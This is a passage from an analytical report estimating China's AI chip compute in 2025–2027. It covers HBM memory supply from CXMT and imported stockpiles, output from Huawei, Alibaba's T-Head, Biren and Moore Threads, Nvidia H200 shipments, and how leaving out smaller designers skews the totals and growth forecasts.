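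News reports on CXMT's progress since then conflict. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relays a Korean report that CXMT was still testing HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites another Korean outlet's report that mass production would start in 2026 and that CXMT was converting about 20 percent of its output to HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. Twenty percent of that would be 70,000, more than twice their estimate for HBM.

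CXMT has also begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the next generation. Notebookcheck describes this as "risk production", an early run with negligible yields. Wafer figures are therefore a poor guide to the number of finished stacks, since a memory maker can devote thousands of wafers to HBM and get few usable stacks.

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That range allows for almost no packaging losses, which is why the forecaster estimated only 175,000 chips from the same number of stacks.

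Epoch AI's newer model gives a similar amount of memory using a different method. It estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in 2026, with four 24 GB stacks per chip. In the model, Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and all the output of XMC, a smaller memory maker that produces a tenth as much as CXMT. These figures imply that CXMT makes about 1.1 million usable stacks after packaging losses, equivalent to 1.7 million 16 GB stacks. The agreement adds only limited support because Epoch AI took its wafer estimates from SemiAnalysis.

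These results depend heavily on timing. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis' wafer estimates as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of each year, and allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished chip. Without these two adjustments, the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM would be four times as large. The forecaster's two cases differ by about as much, and the lower case fits the recent evidence much better.

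A quarter of CXMT's HBM would give the other designers about 280,000 stacks, enough for 47,000 M890s. But IDC counts more than 430,000 cards from Chinese designers other than Huawei in the first half of 2026 alone. Nearly all of those cards must have used older stocks of memory, memory from abroad, or something other than HBM.

### The imported stockpile

Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million HBM stacks from abroad before the US controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement, according to SemiAnalysis. Most of Samsung's stacks were HBM2e, the type TechNode lists for Alibaba's main chip, the 810E, so that chip could have used the same stock as Huawei's.

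Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile went to Huawei, which leaves 2.6 million stacks for everyone else. That seems too few, because IDC counts 398,000 T-Head cards from January 2025 to June 2026. If all were 810Es with six stacks each, and packaging yield was 80 percent, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, T-Head alone would have needed about 3 million stacks. Some of its cards may have been older models without HBM, or Alibaba may have had another source. Otherwise, Huawei's share was below 80 percent.

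A smaller share of the memory stockpile would reduce Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI subtracts the memory Huawei used through 2025 and finds enough left for about 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei had started with 70 percent of the stockpile, it would have enough left for only 150,000. The shared-supply argument is correct here because memory that went into an 810E could not also go into a 910C.

Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. Some HBM also reaches China in breach of the export controls, but estimates of the amount are speculative. That memory increases the total supply, but Chinese designers presumably compete for it too, so one designer's chips still use memory that another could have used and don't add to the total.

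These limits constrain any large target for 2026, including Cambricon's reported goal of 500,000 chips. If each chip needs even four stacks of HBM, that goal would take 2 million stacks before any losses, which is all the HBM SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make that year. Cambricon could come close only with a large stock of imported memory. DIGITIMES also lists unstable HBM supply and low yields for advanced dies among the limits on Chinese vendors.

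### Chips that use other memory

Huawei has partly worked around the shortage. Its Ascend 950PR has the same processor dies as the 950DT but probably uses memory closer to LPDDR, the low-power type found in phones. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities. The 950PR's memory is slower, so Huawei intends the chip mainly for processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth.

Tom's Hardware reported a plan for 750,000 of these chips in 2026, and Epoch AI uses that number. At about 0.5 H100e each, they would supply roughly 380,000 H100e, equal to 43 percent of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects from Huawei this year. A model that converts HBM only into 910Cs would leave out all of this compute. Such a model was more reasonable in 2025, when IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relayed a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch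 AI now expects 430,000, all with imported memory.

Smaller designers also sell chips without HBM. Moore Threads' S4000 appears to use GDDR, the type of memory found on graphics cards, given its low memory bandwidth. Many of the cheap inference cards in IDC's count probably use GDDR or LPDDR as well. In 2025 SemiAnalysis considered both types too slow for running leading models at large scale, so these cards are less useful than their arithmetic ratings suggest. But making them does not reduce the HBM available to Huawei.

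Graphics-memory cards still need dies, so they would compete with other AI chips if wafers were the real limit. But the 950PR suggests they might not need many wafers. Its two dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, and a wafer holds about 143 of them. At a defect rate that left 30 percent of the 910C's larger dies working, about 48 percent of the 950PR's would work, so making 750,000 chips a year would take only about 1,800 wafers a month. If SMIC's yields are anywhere near this level, a graphics-memory card from Moore Threads mostly adds to China's total AI compute.

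### Supply after 2026

The memory shortage should ease. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, partly because of government pressure. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall to 70 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028. Under these estimates, the other designers would get the output of 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, almost five times as much as at the end of 2026, while Huawei's amount would nearly triple.

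By 2030, according to Epoch AI, CXMT could have ten times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026, and other Chinese companies, including JHICC and Swaysure, may be making it too. If memory becomes plentiful, the supply of logic dies could become the main constraint. Designers would then compete mainly for logic wafers, and the chip that makes the best use of a wafer may not be the one that makes the best use of a memory stack.

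The newer chips should also narrow the difference in computing power per unit of memory. T-Head's V900 may provide about 4 to 8 H100e per 1,000 GB, compared with about 6 for Huawei's 910C and 1.6 for T-Head's 810E. By 2027, giving memory to Alibaba instead of Huawei may therefore reduce China's total rated computing power only slightly or not at all.

Demand from more designers could also eventually increase supply. Biren sought almost $900 million in July 2026, saying it needed the money to "ramp up the production" of its next GPUs (The Next Web, 2026). Advance payments from companies like Biren can help a foundry or memory maker finance new lines. But equipment takes a long time to install, export controls restrict what Chinese manufacturers can buy, and the government would support these plants anyway. Biren's money is unlikely to have added many chips to the total for 2026.

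### Why the argument does not protect sales counts

In an estimate built from sales, such as Epoch AI's database, Alibaba's chips add to the total even if they use memory that Huawei could have used. Huawei would then sell fewer chips, and its sales figures would already reflect the loss.

Suppose Huawei uses three-quarters of the 7 million stacks in the example, and T-Head uses the rest to make 810Es. The true total is then 380,000 H100e. Assuming that all the memory went to Huawei gives 466,000, which is 23 percent too high. Counting only Huawei's sales gives 349,000, which is 8 percent too low. If the remaining stacks went into S5000s instead, the estimate based on memory supply would be only 2 percent too low, but the sales count would be 26 percent too low.

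ChinaTalk adds the smaller designers' chips to Huawei's recorded sales. This does not count any memory twice, even if every company bought its memory from the same supplier.

Like a sales count, some supply models leave out other designers' chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for Huawei in 2026 is based on memory supply, after setting aside a quarter of CXMT's HBM and a fifth of the imported stockpile for other designers. A total for all Chinese-made chips must also include those designers' output.

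## The totals recalculated with the missing designers

### The stock of chips

ChinaTalk counts about 77,000 H100e from Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, nine-tenths of it from Alibaba. It counts about 204,000 H100e from all nine designers other than Huawei. Their share of China's compute depends on what else the total includes.

| What the total includes | Total (H100e) | Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads | All nine designers |
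|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Chinese-made and legally imported chips | 1.36 million | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| The same plus rented chips | 2.84 million | 2.7% | 7.2% |

The second row is closest to Epoch AI's "China" category, so omitting the nine designers causes twice the percentage error there that it does in ChinaTalk's full total.

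These counts stop at different dates, some as early as June 2025. By mid-2026 T-Head had shipped about 559,000 chips, or 67,000 to 112,000 H100e depending on which of the 810E's ratings is used. Another year of sales, estimated from revenue, brings Moore Threads to between 10,000 and 26,000 H100e and Biren to between 10,000 and 14,000. The total for the three companies is then 87,000 to 152,000 H100e.

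The combined share of Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads hardly changes, because Huawei grew too. If Huawei made 440,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, half of what Epoch AI expects for the year, the three companies would have 6 to 10 percent of all Chinese-made compute at mid-year. Newer sales data for Moore Threads and Biren therefore don't contradict ChinaTalk's figure of 8.5 percent.

### China's share of the world

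Adding the nine designers' 204,000 H100e to both the Chinese and world totals raises China's share in Epoch AI's figures from just over 5 percent to about 6.2 percent. Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads account for 0.4 points of that one-point increase.

Smuggled chips raise China's share more. The world total already includes them as Nvidia sales, so counting them increases only China's total. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e raises the share by 3.3 percentage points.

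The missing designers would need to have sold about a million H100e to lift China's share from 5 to 10 percent. At their average rating of 0.17 H100e per card, that is more than 6 million cards, five times as many as ChinaTalk counts.

### The yearly flow

The 2026 forecast that left out Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads measures compute in B300-equivalents, based on TPP. A B300 equals about 3.8 H100s on this measure because TPP counts its very fast 4-bit mode. At 8 bits the ratio is only about 2.5.

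IDC counts 838,000 cards from designers other than Huawei in 2025:

- 838,000 × 0.17 ≈ 142,000 H100e
- 142,000 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 37,000 B300-equivalents

Adding the omitted companies would raise the forecast total only slightly, from 320,000 to about 357,000, which is still well inside the forecast's interval of 150,000 to 600,000. But the forecaster's median for Huawei chips made by SMIC was only 40,000, so the omitted companies' total was about as large as a component the forecaster thought worth estimating separately.

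The comparison sets 2025 sales against a 2026 forecast, and the average rating of 0.17 comes from several years of sales. The choice of card count affects the result more than the choice of rating. Applying ChinaTalk's separate ratings to the designers that IDC names gives about 39,000 B300-equivalents. DIGITIMES' narrower definition leaves only about 400,000 to 450,000 cards for these designers, which would be 18,000 to 20,000 B300-equivalents. Using the 8-bit ratio of 2.5 would raise the first result, based on the average rating, to 57,000.

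Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads alone supplied about 12,000 to 15,000 B300-equivalents in 2025, or 4 or 5 percent of the forecast total. This estimate is based on IDC's count for Alibaba's T-Head and on revenue for the other two.

### How many H200s reached China in 2026

The forecaster expected H200s to supply about 192,000 B300-equivalents. That is roughly 730,000 H200s when converted by TPP, rather than the 480,000 that the 8-bit ratio gives.

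US permission was not the obstacle. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If all 879,000 were H200s, they would equal 231,000 B300-equivalents, more than the forecast. But the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

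Far fewer Nvidia H200s reached China than the United States had approved. Reuters had found no deliveries by May. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that in August ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each, though the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and intermediaries had brought in small additional quantities.

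If "several" means four to six, about 50,000 H200s had reached the mainland. A reasonable range is 20,000 to 100,000, with the low end covering only ByteDance and Tencent. A higher number is hard to rule out completely, since the Information reported in July that Beijing might eventually approve up to 200,000. But Nvidia has stopped shipping and assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China in its outlook for the quarter ending in January, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

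Nvidia said H200 sales in China were below 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, which gives a rough check. It reported that this revenue rose to $107.6 billion in the third quarter. If sales stayed below 1 percent in both the second and third quarters, Nvidia sold at most about 79,000 H200s in China, assuming a price of $25,000 per chip.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with this. At the same price, they would cost $15 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's third-quarter data-centre revenue. Kessler's statement covered Hong Kong, so nearly all of them must have arrived after mid-July. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) noted that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China at that time. Nvidia may have sold far more than it expected or not yet booked the sales, or intermediaries may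 have bought the chips elsewhere. The stockpile could also be smaller than the report's two unnamed sources believe.

Including or excluding the stockpile of 158,000 B300-equivalents can change the total more than adding the missing designers does. The stockpile belongs in a count of chips that Chinese companies own, if they have paid for it, but not in a count of working chips on the mainland.

### 2026 without most of the H200s

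In the low case for 2026, every designer sells as much in the second half as in the first. In the high case, second-half sales are 37 percent higher, the increase that IDC's forecast implies for the whole market.

For T-Head, both cases count the first half's 133,000 cards as 810Es at 0.15 H100e each. For the second half, the low case assumes that half the cards are M890s at 0.30, and the high case assumes 182,000 cards, all M890s at 0.61. The estimates for Moore Threads and Biren combine chip counts derived from their revenue with the lowest and highest ratings for their products.

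| Designer | Low case (H100e) | High case (H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 50,000 | 131,000 |
| Moore Threads | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| Biren | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX | 115,000 | 137,000 |
| Total | 177,000 | 319,000 |
| Total in B300-equivalents | 47,000 | 84,000 |

The fourth row uses the midpoints of IDC's ranges, and 2025 sales rates for MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. Enflame is missing because it has no recent unit count.

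The low case is closer to what Chinese memory makers can support. An M890 appears to need six stacks of HBM3, so the high case would require 1.1 million stacks for T-Head alone. Epoch AI's figures leave only about 280,000 Chinese-made stacks for all the smaller designers in 2026. Even the low case would take 400,000, so T-Head would need some imported memory to reach it.

The next table adds both cases to three versions of the forecast. The percentages are shares of the total including the missing designers.

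| Version of the 2026 forecast | Before adding them (B300-equivalents) | Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads | All missing designers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, with the expected H200s | 320,000 | 4–12% | 13–21% |
| Only 50,000 H200s | 141,000 | 9–21% | 25–37% |
| Only 50,000 H200s, and Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei | 293,000 | 5–13% | 14–22% |

The second row's figure for Huawei, 80,000 B300-equivalents, is probably far too low, so the omission looks more serious than it should once most of the H200s are removed. IDC counts 572,000 Huawei cards in the first half of 2026. Even if they averaged 0.34 H100e, the rating of the older 910B, they would equal 51,000 B300-equivalents in six months, more than the forecaster's median for a full year of SMIC-made chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for the year converts to about 232,000 B300-equivalents.

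The third row is therefore the best guide, although it may count some Ascends with foreign-made dies twice. Huawei's extra output roughly replaces the missing H200s, and the smaller designers have about the same share as in the original forecast. Given the memory shortage, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads would probably supply closer to 5 percent than to 13 percent.

### What the V900 could add in 2027

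T-Head's next chip could change these proportions, because one V900 may equal 0.9 to 1.8 H100e.

In a low case for 2027, T-Head again ships 266,000 cards, but the V900 arrives late and makes up only a quarter of them. If each V900 counts as 0.9 H100e and each M890 as 0.30, T-Head supplies 120,000 H100e, or 32,000 B300-equivalents. In a high case, T-Head ships 400,000 cards, half of them V900s, and both chips perform at the top of their ranges. T-Head then supplies 482,000 H100e, or 127,000 B300-equivalents, which is nearly as much compute as Huawei sold in 2025.

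The high case would require about 3 million 24 GB stacks, almost three times the 1.1 million usable stacks CXMT seems likely to make in 2026. CXMT plans a large expansion, but T-Head would be competing with Huawei for its output, so the high case is better treated as an upper limit than as an outcome with a 50% chance.

Moore Threads' main possible addition is the 100,000-GPU cluster it plans with JD Cloud. If the two companies built all of it with S5000s in 2027, it would add about 13,000 B300-equivalents.

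Nvidia may also return to the market with a weaker product. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that complies with the export rules, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source told Reuters that Nvidia's partners might get 5 to 10 percent of what they requested, and another said that Nvidia could make at most 3 million cards worldwide in 2027. Kwon's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026) reports that commercial shipments should start in the first quarter of 2027, so these cards add nothing to the 2026 total.

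Five to 10 percent of 6 million is 300,000 to 600,000 cards. A card below the 4,800 TPP threshold equals at most about 0.30 H100e, so these cards would add no more than 24,000 to 47,000 B300-equivalents, which is about as much as T-Head's low case. A 2027 forecast that includes these cards but leaves out T-Head would omit a source of compute that is probably as large.

### The omission beside other errors

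| Source of error | Affects | Size (H100e) |
|---|---|---:|
| Leaving out Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads | Stock | 77,000 |
| Leaving out all nine designers | Stock | 204,000 |
| Huawei's product mix in 2025 | Stock | 166,000 |
| Smuggling, width of ChinaTalk's range | Stock | 1.15 million |
| Rented compute, width of ChinaTalk's range | Stock | 1.2 million |
| Leaving out Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads | 2026 flow | 62,000–182,000 |
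| Leaving out all but Huawei | 2026 flow | 177,000–319,000 |
| Chinese HBM output, 2 or 7 million stacks | 2026 flow | 333,000 |
| Expected H200s that did not arrive | 2026 flow | 680,000 |
| Huawei's volume, forecaster's median against Epoch AI's | 2026 flow | 728,000 |

The last row somewhat overstates the disagreement, because Epoch AI's figure includes Ascends that use imported parts, while the forecaster's median covers only Ascends made by SMIC. Huawei's volume is still one of the two largest uncertainties for 2026. The forecaster's error on the H200s was also several times the likely contribution of Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads.

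ChinaTalk's range for the whole stock would narrow from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e to about 2.2 to 4.0 million if the errors in the estimate's four parts were independent. Leaving out all nine designers would move the central estimate about a third of the way to the lower end, and leaving out only Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads would move it about an eighth. Epoch AI warns that errors in separate estimates can be correlated, and a shared cause of error would widen the range again.

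A wide range is a poor reason to leave these designers out, though. Leaving out a designer's sales always makes the total too low, while an error in the smuggling estimate could make it too high or too low. The omission is also easy to correct. Nobody can currently determine how many chips ByteDance rents in Malaysia, but an analyst can improve the central estimate by adding 70,000 H100e for T-Head, with a range of 50,000 to 110,000.

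The H100e measure may overstate how much the correction matters to users. An eight-card H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China in late October, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is more than 750,000 yuan per H100e, server included, while Cambricon's average price in 2025 was about 226,000 yuan per H100e. Scarcity must explain much of the gap, since the H200's price per H100e a year earlier was close to Cambricon's. But buyers who pay three times as much for the same rated speed evidently don't regard the two chips as interchangeable.

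### Which conclusions change

The conclusion that the United States leads China changes least. Epoch AI's October estimate gives the United States about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China. If that estimate left out all nine designers, adding them would lower the ratio to about 6.5, and the United States would still be well ahead.

Including the smaller designers changes estimates of China's self-sufficiency more than estimates of its total compute. In ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, Chinese designers supply 50 percent of the compute, but only 43 percent if Huawei is the only one included. The gap is wider in IDC's count of cards shipped in 2025, where the Chinese share is 41 percent with the smaller designers and 26 percent without them. Analysts judging how far China could manage without Nvidia should therefore include these designers, especially T-Head.

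Counting only Huawei's chips also makes the export controls look more effective than they were, because the companies left out gained the most when Nvidia's H20 disappeared. Chinese buyers acquired about 224,000 H100e of H20s over the whole time Nvidia sold them. Designers other than Huawei shipped about 142,000 H100e in 2025 alone, nearly two-thirds as much. The H20's fast memory makes it much better for inference than its H100e total implies, so the smaller designers replaced a smaller share of its practical value.

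If Beijing admitted all 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong, they would supply almost three times as much compute as all the chips ChinaTalk counts as sold by the nine designers. Including the missing designers therefore only slightly changes an estimate of what allowing H200 sales would do.

Leaving out the other designers may distort growth forecasts most, because Huawei's growth rate is a poor substitute for theirs. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's computing power sold will grow by 66 percent in 2026, from 530,000 to 880,000 H100e. The other designers grow by about 25 percent in the low case above and 125 percent in the high case. T-Head's possible range is wider still, from 40,000 H100e in 2025 to between 120,000 and 482,000 in 2027. Applying Huawei's growth rate to all Chinese chips could therefore make a forecast much too high or much too low, even with a perfect count of the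 chips sold so far.
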